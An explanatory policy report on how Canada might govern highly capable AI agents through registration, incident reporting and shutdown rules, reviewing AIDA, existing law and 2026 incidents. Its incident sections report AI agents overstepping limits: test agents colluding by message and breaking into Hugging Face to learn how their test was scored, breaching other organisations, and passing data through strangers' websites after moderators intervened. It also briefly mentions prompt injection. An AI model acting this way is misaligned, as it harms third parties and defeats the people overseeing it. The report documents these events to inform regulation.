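# Governing highly capable AI agents in Canada: registration, incident reporting and shutdown requirements

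## What are highly capable AI agents, and what would the three kinds of rule do?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools over several steps to complete a task for a user or an organisation. Unlike a chatbot that only describes the flights to Halifax, an agent can book one. Companies now sell agents that shop, schedule meetings, write software and issue refunds, and governments have begun to ask what rules the most capable agents need. As of December 2026, Canada has no general AI statute. The federal government launched a national strategy, *AI for All*, on June 4, 2026. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal department that leads on AI policy, then opened a consultation. In ISED's *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency*, the government asks Canadians how it might track serious AI incidents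 and agents' activity, and leaves open whether it should act at all.

Canada could adopt three kinds of rule for such systems: a duty to register them, a duty to report serious incidents, and a requirement that somebody be able to shut them down. All three are familiar kinds of rule. For example, operators of aircraft, trains and pipelines in Canada already have to report accidents. Deciding what an AI rule would apply to is harder, because "AI" covers several different things made by different companies.

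### Models, systems and agents

A mid-sized company might want help paying its suppliers. Any AI product it buys is built on a **model**, a very large set of numbers (called parameters or weights) that training has adjusted so that the model turns an input into a plausible output. The model cannot make payments on its own. A software firm builds a **system** around it, with a screen to type into, standing instructions, filters and perhaps a store of documents, so that the company's staff can ask questions about an invoice.

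The system becomes an **agent** when it has tools and permission to use them in sequence. Suppose the company gives it access to the accounts mailbox, a payment card and the supplier database, and an employee types "settle this month's invoices". The agent opens the mail, looks up each supplier, compares the amounts, pays what is due and sends confirmations. The result of each step goes back into the model as input, and the model produces the next step. Unless someone has built in a pause for approval, no human sees each payment before it goes out.

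Each tool an agent can use increases the harm a mistake can do. An agent with access only to the mailbox can leak a message. If it also has the card, it can overspend, and if it has the database as well, it can corrupt the records that would have shown the overspending. A stranger can also exploit this combination of tools by sending an invoice that contains hidden instructions, which is known as prompt injection. ISED accordingly attributes the risks of agents to the interaction between the model, its tools, the data and actions available to it, and the other agents it encounters.

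"Highly capable" can mean that an agent runs on a powerful model or that it has wide permissions. A **frontier model** is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Laws often define it by a **compute threshold**, an amount of training computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), above which a duty applies. A compute threshold will not cover a mediocre model that has permission to spend a company's money, even though that model can do more immediate damage than a brilliant one with no tools.

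### Who stands where

ISED sorts the supply chain into developers, who build models and systems; deployers, who put AI into the products, services and processes they offer or operate; and users. These roles can overlap, as the payments agent shows. The laboratory that trained the model is a developer. The software firm is both a developer of the system and a deployer of the laboratory's model. The company that uses the agent to pay its bills is a deployer, and its employee is the user.

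ISED's scheme does not include the cloud host, the business that runs the data centres where the model operates. A host may know little about what an agent is doing, but it controls the machines and may be the last party able to stop the agent when the others cannot or will not.

ISED gives the example of a consumer who tells an agent to reorder a household item every month. The agent buys twelve packages, but the consumer wanted one package of twelve. The consumer, the business operating the agent or the original developer could be to blame, and some businesses already say the user is. Each of these parties sees only part of what happens. The operator usually notices the failure first, while the developer is better placed to find the cause and fix it everywhere the model is used.

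With an **open-weight model**, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, the deployer, user and host may all be one person with a computer at home, and the developer may never learn that the agent exists. ISED cites OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, as a reason almost anyone with an internet connection can now set up a personal agent.

### How long a task can an agent finish?

The best-known measurements come from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems. METR gives agents tasks that people have also done and measures each task's length by how long a human expert needs to complete it. An agent's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. METR fits a curve to that decline and finds the task length at which the predicted success rate is 50 percent. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls this length the model's 50% time horizon.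 It refers to the human expert's working time, not the time the agent takes.

METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which the American developer Anthropic released in February 2026, was 12 hours, compared with 3 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025. The confidence interval around the 12 hours ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to Lee (2026) in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. By May, another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, had completed some tasks of roughly 16 hours and reached the upper end of what METR's tasks could measure, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. METR published its next update on November 20, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by the news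 site The Information that the newest models can complete tasks of about one human work week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Both figures are second-hand and best treated as approximate.

Even first-hand figures are imprecise. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one modelling mistake had cut its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent, and that the results were growing more sensitive to analysts' choices as models ran out of tasks they could not do. A tenfold increase in horizon also does not always represent the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for a model. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

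For a regulator, the choice of tasks matters more than the error bars. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's list of how its original tasks differ from real work: a computer can score all of them, none involves other autonomous agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few carry a penalty for a mistake. Paying suppliers differs from those tasks on all four counts. The models did worse when METR added more open-ended tasks in November. When they were asked to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites MIT Technology Review.

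Comparing agents with people on cost gives a similar result. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, from July 2026, METR set six models to speed up the training of a small language model, with up to $10,000 to spend per run, and compared their progress with that of human volunteers. Human work became the better value at a budget between $0 and $3,300, depending on the model. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, goes further and argues that internal data from OpenAI and Google show far shorter horizons on real research work than the benchmark trend implies. He relies on what the two companies chose to publish, and notes that Anthropic has released nothing as detailed, but his argument is consistent with METR's newer results.

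Agents can now sometimes complete long software tasks whose results can be checked. But at the 50% horizon they still fail half the time, and no benchmark records what a failure would have cost if the agent had been using a live payment card. The tests also don't measure how many agents are running in Canada, what permissions their deployers have granted, or how often they cause harm. Only the companies involved have this information, which is a large part of the case for requiring them to report it.

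### Registration, reporting and shutdown

If the payments agent began sending money to the wrong accounts at forty companies in the same week, an official would need to know which model the forty agents share and whom to call. **Registration** addresses this by requiring companies to give an authority specified information about a developer, a model or an agent. It does not require the authority's approval, so a registered company may carry on even if the authority does nothing. Under **licensing**, a company must wait for permission before it trains, releases or operates the system. Licensing can keep a dangerous system off the market, but only if officials can tell which systems are dangerous, and the measurements above suggest that even specialists struggle with that. Registration demands much less of officials, but registering a system does not make it safer.

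The size of a register depends on what must be registered. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models, projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. A small office could register that many models. Agents would be harder to register because a single deployer can start hundreds in a morning and delete them by evening. For agents, the more likely tools are an **agent identifier**, a credential that lets others check which agent is acting and who is responsible for it, and an **activity log**, a time-stamped record of the tools it used and the actions it took. ISED considers neither mature yet.

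**Incident reporting** addresses the lack of information about what has gone wrong. A **serious incident** is an event involving an AI system whose harm or danger is great enough that the law requires a report, and each law sets that level differently. A **near miss** could have caused serious harm but did not. Without a legal duty, companies have good reason not to report, because a report creates a record that a plaintiff or regulator can later use. Public databases of AI incidents do not fill this gap because they rely on events that are already public. A legal duty can fill it if the law specifies a recipient, a trigger, a deadline and a consequence for failing to report. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) checks reporting duties for these four elements and finds that most lack at least one. Even a complete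 duty applies only after an event, so it can help other companies avoid a repeat but does little for the first company affected.

Shutdown rules cover cases where the problem is known but the agent is still running. A **shutdown capability** is the technical and organisational means to stop a system and keep it stopped. For the payments agent, that means ending the program, cancelling the card, revoking its access to the mailbox and the database, and checking that no scheduled job or second agent will start it again. A **shutdown order** is a binding instruction from an authority to stop operating or offering a system. A company can't obey an order without the capability to shut the system down, and if there is no order, the decision is left to a business that loses money by stopping. Once thousands of people have downloaded an open-weight model, no one can shut down every copy.

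A legislature can adopt one of these kinds of rule without the others. South Korea's 2025 AI framework law and its enforcement decree set a compute threshold and impose assessment duties on developers, but as of July 30, 2026, Schwab and colleagues found no channel in them for reporting serious incidents. Leaving out reporting or registration makes shutdown powers harder to use, because an authority without incident reports has little ground for a shutdown order, and one without a register may not know where to send it.

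### Rules on models and rules on uses

Each of the three kinds of rule can apply to models or to uses. A rule on models applies because of a property of the model, such as its training compute, and falls on the developer. A rule on uses applies because of what someone does with AI, such as screening job applicants or moving money, and falls mostly on the deployer. Schwab and colleagues illustrate the first with sexual imagery of children, because a model's ability to produce it depends on training data and safety tuning, which deployers don't choose. A payment card illustrates the second, because the accounts department using a model decides whether to give it one, however the model was trained.

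Most governments outside the United States and China have chosen to regulate how AI is used. In the twenty jurisdictions of the study, prohibitions target what an actor does with a system nearly four times as often as what a system can do, so enforcement usually has to wait until harm occurs. Anton Leicht, a critic whom the study discusses at length, thinks that countries without a frontier developer should accept this and concentrate on deployment, where they have some power. His advice is practical but less suited to agents, because a fault in one widely used model will appear in every agent built on it, and authorities that supervise uses one at a time will treat the resulting failures as unrelated.

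### Canada's position

Canada is one of the countries Leicht has in mind. Schwab and colleagues class it as an "AI middle power", a jurisdiction that matters as a market and a rule-maker but has no frontier developer of its own, so it must govern models made elsewhere "by companies it cannot license or tax". They treat Canada and France as the borderline cases. Cohere, Canada's best-known model developer, trains and releases general-purpose models, but as of July 30, 2026, third-party estimates put its training compute below the 10^26 operations at which California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, begins to apply. One large training run could put Cohere above that threshold, though its business has leaned towards models that customers can run on their own premises. VentureBeat reports that its openly licensed Command A+ has 218 billion parameters but uses only 25 billion of them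 at each step.

If Parliament copied California's threshold, the duties would, on those estimates, fall only on foreign companies. How far Ottawa could enforce them abroad is uncertain. A lower threshold might catch Cohere, in which the federal government has announced an equity investment of up to $1.6 billion, so Ottawa would be regulating a company it partly owned. Gowling WLG's *Investing In Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary of the November budget, gives that figure and reports that the share of Canadian firms using AI rose from 6.1 percent in 2024 to 19.2 percent in 2026. The survey counts AI of every kind, and agents must be a fraction of it, but it does show growth among deployers and their users, the part of the supply chain within reach of Canadian law.

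Canada currently has some of the relevant institutions but few legal requirements. It has a federal research body, the Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI), but Schwab and colleagues found no Canadian provision that requires anyone to report a serious incident caused by a general-purpose model. In November 2026, Canada and Cohere both endorsed a non-binding, France-led declaration that includes a promise of early warning of "serious cyber and AI control incidents", according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*.

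## What have AI agents done that such rules might have caught?

By the time Canada endorsed that declaration, AI agents had already broken into the systems of several organisations unrelated to the agents' tasks. Many of the documented cases of 2026 began while a developer or a government institute was testing new models, and others took place on ordinary public websites. In late November, attackers apparently using AI tools also breached a federal system in Ottawa, but people seem to have directed that attack.

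To judge whether a rule would have helped, a regulator needs to know what the agents affected, when the developer found out, when the victim or its government found out, and who noticed first.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

From July 11 to July 13, 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for download. The agents ran code on 41 servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained credentials and some internal data, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 26. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in a July 28 update that the agents had also got into four accounts on four other online services. OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected.

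AI agents at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face without being told to. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI investigating why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many were stuck on test problems that had no solution, and METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the test was scored. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that 93 percent of the problems the agents discussed came from a set of 198 that none of its models had ever solved.

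Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, stopped it, and published a notice on July 16. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19 an alert on OpenAI's network set off an investigation. The next day OpenAI staff connected the activity to Hugging Face and told Hugging Face, and on July 21 OpenAI told the public. OpenAI took eight days from the start of the intrusion to detect the activity that led it to the cause, and one more to tell Hugging Face. Legal reporting deadlines normally run from when a company learns of an incident, so a deadline would have changed almost nothing here.

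A duty to report near misses might have done more. In late May an OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. On June 27 a security alert led responders to the hacking test, but on-call staff told them they did not need to stop it. On July 5 responders found agents had taken administrator control of an internal system. OpenAI took that system offline and restarted its hacking tests on July 7, four days before the intrusion began. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI says the leaders handling the July 5 incident did not realise how the agents had been communicating, although another team had seen some of it in May.

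If OpenAI had been required to report the July 5 event to an outside authority, someone might have connected the two observations. The chance seems modest, because only six days separated the event from the first break-in, and an official reading a hurried report would probably have understood less than OpenAI's own staff, who missed the event's significance.

A shutdown rule could have made a bigger difference. OpenAI could stop the tests, and did on July 20, but on June 27 nobody thought the evidence called for it. A rule could require a test to halt whenever its agents take control of a system outside the test, leaving less to the judgment of whoever is on call. OpenAI also needed more than one attempt to shut everything down. On July 23 it reported that it had stopped all work involving the model family responsible, but it didn't end the remaining training and use of the main model until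 July 25, and on July 29 it shut down another version it had since identified.

Registration would have helped least. The model behind most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a duty to register models at release would not have covered it. A duty based on training compute might have, because OpenAI describes the prototype as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it sells. Even then, the register would have given Hugging Face little more than a way to contact OpenAI. That could still have been useful, because Hugging Face's investigators found the name of an OpenAI computer among the traces of the attack.

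OpenAI's first account also needed correcting. On July 21 it said that a "pre-release model" was trying to get the test's solutions. A week later it said the model was an internal prototype, and METR's August report found that the agents were mostly trying to understand the scoring. An authority that received only the first account would have been misinformed about both the model and what the agents were trying to do.

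### Other tests that reached real targets

On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that a malicious software package made by one of the models ran on 15 systems. How much a reporting duty would have helped depends on when Anthropic discovered the breaches. If it knew in April, a short deadline would have brought disclosure forward by about three months. If it found them only by reviewing old records in July, a deadline would have made no difference, and Anthropic would have needed to monitor the tests better as they ran to catch the breaches sooner.

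The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had a similar failure. It carried out 122 test runs between July 25 and July 28 with the models' safety filters turned off, according to its technical paper, quoted in *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026). AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, which occurred in ten of the runs, or about 8 percent, according to Schwab and colleagues. Noqta (2026) attributes 17 of the actions to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol, and describes an attempt to attack open-source software projects using fake identities. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no real-world harm. AISI published its account on August 4 and, according to Scientific American, had not anticipated behaviour of that severity.

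Reporting an incident does not always prevent a repeat. On July 21, OpenAI announced that agents in a hacking test had reached the internet and broken into another company. Four days later, AISI, which is about as qualified as anyone to understand such a notice, began runs in which agents again acted against real targets. OpenAI's notice was preliminary, and AISI may have taken precautions that were not enough. Still, a warning only helps if recipients check their own systems before continuing. A reporting rule could make that more likely by letting the authority require other testers to confirm that they have checked.

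A rule that stopped all testing after the first unsanctioned action could have prevented some of the other 18, if staff had seen the first one in time. Registration would not have helped, because AISI already knew which models it was running.

*"No indication" AI agents breached government systems following attack attempt* (Nichols, 2026) also mentions cases involving Google and Meta, but only in a line each. That is too little to establish who knew what and when, so neither case can be used as evidence for or against a rule.

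### Agents on public websites

On June 18 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it 84 days later, on September 10. According to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported AI failures, the agent was carrying out a research task. This case fits a reporting duty best. The victim was identifiable and the files were not public, so few people would dispute that the government should have been told. A duty to notify the government within days of discovery would have shortened the wait, unless OpenAI itself found out only in September.

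The owners of DseWiki, a small German website for programmers, could see something was wrong but could not easily tell who was responsible. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website* (2026) reports that agents made between 15,000 and 18,000 edits to the site over three months. Moderators began deleting the pages in June, and one agent then posted a workaround for the others (Fortune, 2026). Outside researchers found that the activity stopped abruptly after visitors connected to OpenAI came to the site, and they inferred that OpenAI had discovered its agents and shut them down. If they are right, OpenAI was able to stop the agents and did so without telling the public. After Reuters broke the story on September 4, OpenAI acknowledged the event as a misalignment incident, meaning the agents had departed from their instructions or safety limits.

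Besides DseWiki, agents left data for one another on a high-school teacher's chemistry site and on the personal pages of Polish technology workers, as ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* relays from Reuters. None of these cases would meet a definition of a serious incident that required injury or a large financial loss. Together, they showed that agents from separate tasks were using other people's websites to communicate, which is close to what happened before the attack on Hugging Face. Research that Schwab and colleagues cite found that neither California's SB 53 nor the EU's AI Act includes a way to count small related incidents together or a duty to report near misses.

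The Canadian Press' *AI agent attempted to hack Library and Archives Canada* (2026) describes an AI agent's failed attempts to hack the archives on May 28 and June 9. The attempts involved 899 searches of divorce records from 1905 to 1911, and 13 of the searches carried code that probed for weaknesses. Transluce, a San Francisco laboratory that monitors AI activity, found the attempts and told the Canadian government on September 28. The next day, the government's Canadian Centre for Cyber Security said it had no indication of a breach.

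Transluce does not confidently attribute the searches to OpenAI's agents, though it considers them consistent with other incidents that it does attribute to those agents. A reporting rule could have caught the searches only if a developer knew about them. Agent identifiers would have been more useful, because the archive could have seen whose agent was sending the requests and complained in May. But identifiers work only if the agent presents them, and an agent probing a site for weaknesses may not.

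### The attack on federal systems

On November 30 the office of Canada's chief information officer announced that it had detected unauthorised activity on government networks over several weeks. The most serious known result was a breach of the online system that companies use to apply for permits to export controlled goods, including military ones. Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry, learned of the breach on November 25 and restored the system on November 28. The breach affected 4,600 people or organisations and 125,000 documents, according to BetaKit's *AI-assisted cyberattack breached Canada's military export system, government says*.

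The evidence of AI's role is thin. Foreign Affairs Minister Anita Anand said the activity "appears to be" the work of attackers using AI-enabled tools, in a statement quoted in BolNews' *Canada says hackers using AI tools breached government networks*. Infokava's *AI-enabled hackers hit Canada's government networks, breaching export permit system* points out that the government has not named the attackers or linked the breach to similar attacks on the European Commission and a British government department. The government's public statements also do not identify the tools or establish whether an agent carried out any stage of the attack without a person directing it. Global News (2026) reported that Evan Solomon, the AI minister, declined on December 3 to give details of the investigation.

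The Cyber Centre says that, in general, attackers mostly use familiar techniques and weaknesses, and AI lets them find and exploit those weaknesses faster. If that was true of this attack, AI shortened the time the government had to respond, and older software problems may have let the attackers in. The Cyber Centre had urged organisations on June 24 to act on this kind of risk (Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, 2026).

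None of the three rules would clearly have caught this breach. People who break into a government network will not register their agents or report themselves. If the attackers used a commercial model through an account, the developer could have closed the account, and the developer's records might have helped investigators. A duty to report suspected misuse could then have given the government an early lead. If they ran an open-weight model on their own machines, no developer could have seen or stopped the attack. Until the government publishes more, the breach is a much stronger argument for better security on federal systems than for rules on agents.

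### How long the victims waited

The table counts each delay from the first known activity, except for the federal attack, whose starting date is not public.

| Case (2026) | Activity | Developer or tester learned | Victim, government or public told | Delay | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 19 (alert), July 20 (link to victim) | Victim told July 20 | 9 days | Hugging Face; OpenAI traced the cause |
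| Anthropic's tests | From April | Unclear | Public told July 30 | At least 91 days for the earliest tests | Unclear; Anthropic disclosed it |
| AISI's tests | July 25–28 | Unclear | Public told August 4 | 10 days | AISI |
| Australian Medicare portal | June 18 | Unclear | Government told September 10 | 84 days | Unclear |
| DseWiki | Three months; deletions from June | Unclear | Public told September 4 | At least 66 days from the first deletions | Moderators saw the edits; researchers traced them |
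| Library and Archives Canada | May 28 and June 9 | No developer confirmed | Government told September 28 | 123 and 111 days | Transluce |
| Federal export permit system | Start unknown | No developer identified | Public told November 30 | 5 days from discovery on November 25 | Federal government |

Each delay has two parts: the time before anyone responsible notices, and the time before that person tells the victim. Only the Hugging Face case can be divided this way with any confidence, and there the first part was eight times as long as the second. A deadline affects only the second part. In the Medicare case, the 84 days could be almost entirely slow detection or almost entirely delay in telling the victim. A useful incident report would therefore have to state both when the incident happened and when the developer first had the information, so that an authority can tell whether a company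 monitored poorly or withheld what it knew.

### Bad tests and voluntary disclosure

One can reasonably argue that these cases do not call for new law. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran without the safeguards on OpenAI's commercial products, which the company says would have flagged what they were doing. AISI had also turned off safety filters, and Anthropic blamed misconfigured tests. On this view, the problem is how a few laboratories run experiments, and a Canadian who asks an agent to book a flight faces no comparable danger. Developers also came forward voluntarily in several cases. OpenAI went public a day after linking its agents to the Hugging Face attack, gave outside researchers access and published a long technical report.

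Sceptics also object to how people describe the cases. BetaKit recommends a conversation between the AI critic Ed Zitron and the computer scientist Cal Newport under the heading "No, AI is not autonomously hacking", and complains that even METR's researchers write of agents "colluding". The criticism is fair, because such language can hide the people who designed the tests and decided to keep them running. But it is no reason to avoid regulation, since all three kinds of rule put duties on people and companies.

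The argument about bad tests is less convincing. Hugging Face had to clean up its servers whether the cause was a test or a product. Developers also test their most capable models internally before selling them, sometimes with safeguards off to measure what the models can do. New dangers are therefore likely to appear first in those tests, and a rule that applied only from release would miss them. The Medicare portal case also arose during a research task, not a hacking test.

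Voluntary disclosure has a mixed record. Anthropic volunteered bad news, but nine days after OpenAI's announcement had already put others on alert. OpenAI's own announcement came five days after Hugging Face had gone public. Outsiders exposed the DseWiki and Library and Archives cases, and the public learned about the wiki from Reuters. Citing four people familiar with the matter, Reuters also reported that some people inside OpenAI, including legal advisers, resisted efforts to widen the investigation of the wiki case. OpenAI says it is false that its lawyers discouraged an investigation. Willison, who quotes both sides, sees no sense in covering up an incident whose traces were still on dozens of public websites. Anonymous accounts can't settle what happened inside the company.

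OpenAI cooperated with METR, but it set the dates that the investigators could examine, which excluded both the earlier incidents in training and the later attack on OpenAI's own network. It could also remove any non-public information from the report. METR says that, apart from the removals the report points out, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR also admits that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of its drafting decisions. According to The Decoder, METR has since called for independent investigations of root causes, in which researchers could run the models involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff.

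An investigator with legal powers could investigate without being invited. But a legal duty to report can discourage companies from looking carefully for problems, because they must report whatever they find. A reporting rule would need to protect companies that search for problems and penalise those that don't.

### What the incident counts leave out

Schwab and colleagues cite figures from the AI Incident Database, which recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, an increase of 55 percent. They treat such counts as a sign of a rising pattern, not a complete picture. The database builds its entries from published reports, so a year in which more journalists cover AI will produce more entries even if agents behave no worse. Its entry on Hugging Face rests on 12 reports, the one on the Medicare portal on six, and the one on an OpenAI agent that reportedly compromised an internal chip-design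 server on one.

Comparisons between companies have the same problem. OpenAI appears in most of the cases above, but that could reflect how many agents it runs, how much it discloses or how closely reporters and researchers now watch it. The database covers many kinds of AI failure, and its totals don't measure severity, because an attack by 700 agents counts as one entry, the same as a single agent's mistake.

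A count of incidents also can't give a rate without the total number of runs. AISI published both numbers, ten runs out of 122, but they come from two difficult hacking challenges with the safety filters off, so the rate doesn't apply to agents that shop or pay invoices.

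## What does Canadian law already require?

No Canadian statute deals specifically with AI agents, but the businesses that run them must obey privacy, consumer and criminal law. Parliament has considered one bill on AI systems in general, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), but never passed it. AIDA included a duty to report harm and a power to order a company to stop using a system, so it is an earlier federal proposal for incident reporting and shutdown requirements.

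### What AIDA would have required

AIDA was Part 3 of Bill C-27, which the federal government introduced on June 16, 2022. The first version applied mainly to "high-impact" systems and left the definition of that term to later regulations. Anyone who designed, developed, supplied or operated such a system in interprovincial or international trade would have had to assess its risks, reduce them and keep records. They would also have had to notify the minister "as soon as feasible" if the system's use caused material harm or was likely to (original section 12, reproduced in Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice, *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27*, 2023). According to the law firm BLG (2022), harm meant physical or psychological harm to an individual, damage to an individual's property, or an individual's economic loss.

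Because of the word "individual", the operator would have had nothing to report if the payments agent described earlier had emptied a company's bank account, unless a person also lost money.

In November 2023 the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, sent a Commons committee a heavily rewritten version with an official guide. The rewrite, ISED (2023), replaced the missing definition with seven classes of use:

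- employment decisions
- decisions about which services a person gets, in what order and at what cost
- biometric identification, and the use of biometric data to assess behaviour or state of mind
- moderation and ranking of online content
- health care and emergency services
- decisions by courts and administrative bodies about individuals
- policing

A system was high-impact if any of its intended uses fell into one of these classes. An agent that shortlists job applicants would have qualified, but one that pays suppliers would not have.

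The rewrite also added a category for general-purpose systems, defined as those designed to be used or adapted for use in many fields. It set no compute threshold, so a system built on a small model could qualify as easily as one built on a frontier model. Before supplying such a system for the first time, a company had to assess foreseeable harms, test its safeguards, build in features for human oversight and have a qualified outsider check its compliance. A laboratory's assistant that can browse, write code and shop would almost certainly have counted. The software firm's payments agent is harder to classify, because the firm built it for a single job that is not on the high-impact list. Section 8.1 covered modified general-purpose systems only if they were still general-purpose after the change.

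Operators of high-impact and general-purpose systems would sometimes have had to stop them without waiting for an order. An operator with reasonable grounds to suspect that a system had caused serious harm, or that its safeguards against serious harm were not working, would have had to find out whether this was true. If it was, the operator would have had to stop the system until better safeguards were in place, report to a new AI and Data Commissioner, and notify the commissioner again on restarting. According to the guide, this would have included near misses.

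The rewrite set no deadline for the report and left such details to regulations. It also put the duty to report on whoever managed the system's operations, so a laboratory that only supplied a model to other companies would not have had to report what it learned unless regulations required it. The guide lists incident reporting among the duties that apply before release, but section 7, which sets out those duties, doesn't include it.

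The minister could also order a system stopped. In the 2022 text, this power applied to high-impact systems whose use created "a serious risk of imminent harm". The 2023 version extended it to general-purpose systems and changed the test to "a risk of imminent and serious harm", so the harm itself had to be serious. After an audit, the minister could order a system taken out of service if nothing else would bring the company into compliance. Either order would have had the force of a Federal Court order once the government filed it with that court.

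AIDA's list of duties did not include registration. The commissioner could have demanded a company's own assessment of whether its system was high-impact or general-purpose, but only after learning that the company and the system existed.

### Objections to AIDA, and its end

Businesses and parliamentarians complained most often that the 2022 bill was unclear. MPs were being asked to approve duties for a category of system that the government would define later. Developers worried about being responsible for what happened after they handed a system over. Others wanted the bill to cover the government's own use of AI, which it did not.

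Critics also objected that the bill made the minister of ISED, which promotes the AI industry, the industry's regulator. Blakes, another law firm, describes the original commissioner's job as supporting the minister in enforcing the act. The rewrite partly answered the objection by giving the commissioner power to investigate and audit, and to refuse the minister's request for an audit if there were no reasonable grounds for it. But the commissioner would still have worked inside ISED, and only the minister could have ordered a shutdown.

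The bill passed second reading on April 24, 2023. It was still in committee when the parliamentary session ended on January 6, 2025, according to the official record (Parliament of Canada, *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022*, 2022). Because it had not passed, it died with the session. In June 2026 the government confirmed that it would not introduce a successor, according to *SCITUS* (Etemad, 2026), a survey of Canadian AI rules by a consultant who developed his own compliance framework.

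Even if AIDA had passed, it would not have applied to much of what happened in 2026. The Government of Canada's *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)* (2023) allowed at least two years after royal assent for writing regulations and bringing them into force. According to the same document, companies would not have had to demonstrate compliance during research and development, and OpenAI's prototype attacked Hugging Face during a test. AIDA also counted only harm to individuals, and Hugging Face is a company. The duty to stop and report is still worth copying, but a new version would have to cover tests and harm to organisations.

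### Laws that apply to agents today

Without AIDA, an agent falls under whatever law governs the activity it carries out. The federal Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA) governs how companies collect, use and disclose personal information in commercial activity. Osler's *Finding the balance* (2026) points out that its requirements are the same whether a person or an AI system processes the data. If the payments agent emailed a customer's bank details to a stranger, the company would be as responsible as if a clerk had sent them. It would also have to report the breach to the privacy commissioner if there was a real risk of significant harm. If the agent paid a corporate supplier twice, PIPEDA would probably not apply to the mistake.

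The commissioner can investigate and recommend changes, according to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a guide by the law firm Baker McKenzie. A recommendation is much weaker than an order to stop, which AIDA would have allowed.

Quebec's Law 25 has a stricter rule. A business that makes a decision about someone using only automated processing of their personal information must disclose this, and the person can have a human review the decision. An agent that rejected rental applications by itself could fall under that rule. If an employee approved each rejection, the decision might no longer count as exclusively automated, even if the employee gave it little thought.

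Ontario's rules are narrower. Since January 1, 2026, employers have had to disclose in public job postings that they use AI to screen, assess or select applicants. The province's Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act covers AI in the public sector, but Etemad reports that its AI provisions were still awaiting regulations as of July 2026. Neither law requires private companies to report incidents involving their AI agents.

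#### Who pays for an agent's mistake?

Consumer protection law prohibits misleading claims and unfair treatment, and people who suffer a loss can sue for negligence or over a defective product. The closest Canadian decision to a case about an AI agent's mistake is *Moffatt v Air Canada*, from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal in 2024. A chatbot on the airline's website told a customer that the airline accepted retroactive applications for bereavement fares, but its policy did not allow them. The tribunal held Air Canada, as the chatbot's deployer, liable for negligent misrepresentation.

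*Moffatt* is useful to consumers, but it was decided by a small claims tribunal whose decisions do not bind the courts. The case also concerned a false statement, and an agent can cause damage without making one. If ISED's shopper receives twelve packages instead of one, there may be no misrepresentation. The shopper would have to rely on the contract, consumer protection law, or proof that someone designed or ran the agent carelessly.

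A company in Hugging Face's position has no contract with the agent's operator, so it would need to show that the operator or developer owed it a duty of care and failed to take reasonable precautions. Chambers found only a handful of Canadian decisions that deal in substance with generative AI of any kind. It is therefore hard to predict how a court would divide a loss between the laboratory, the software firm and the business using the agent.

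The Criminal Code covers breaking into computers, identity crimes and tampering with data. Someone who directs an agent to commit these crimes can be as guilty as someone who commits them personally. But these offences generally require intent. Because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being instructed to, a prosecutor would struggle to find a person who intended the attack.

#### Rules that apply before harm

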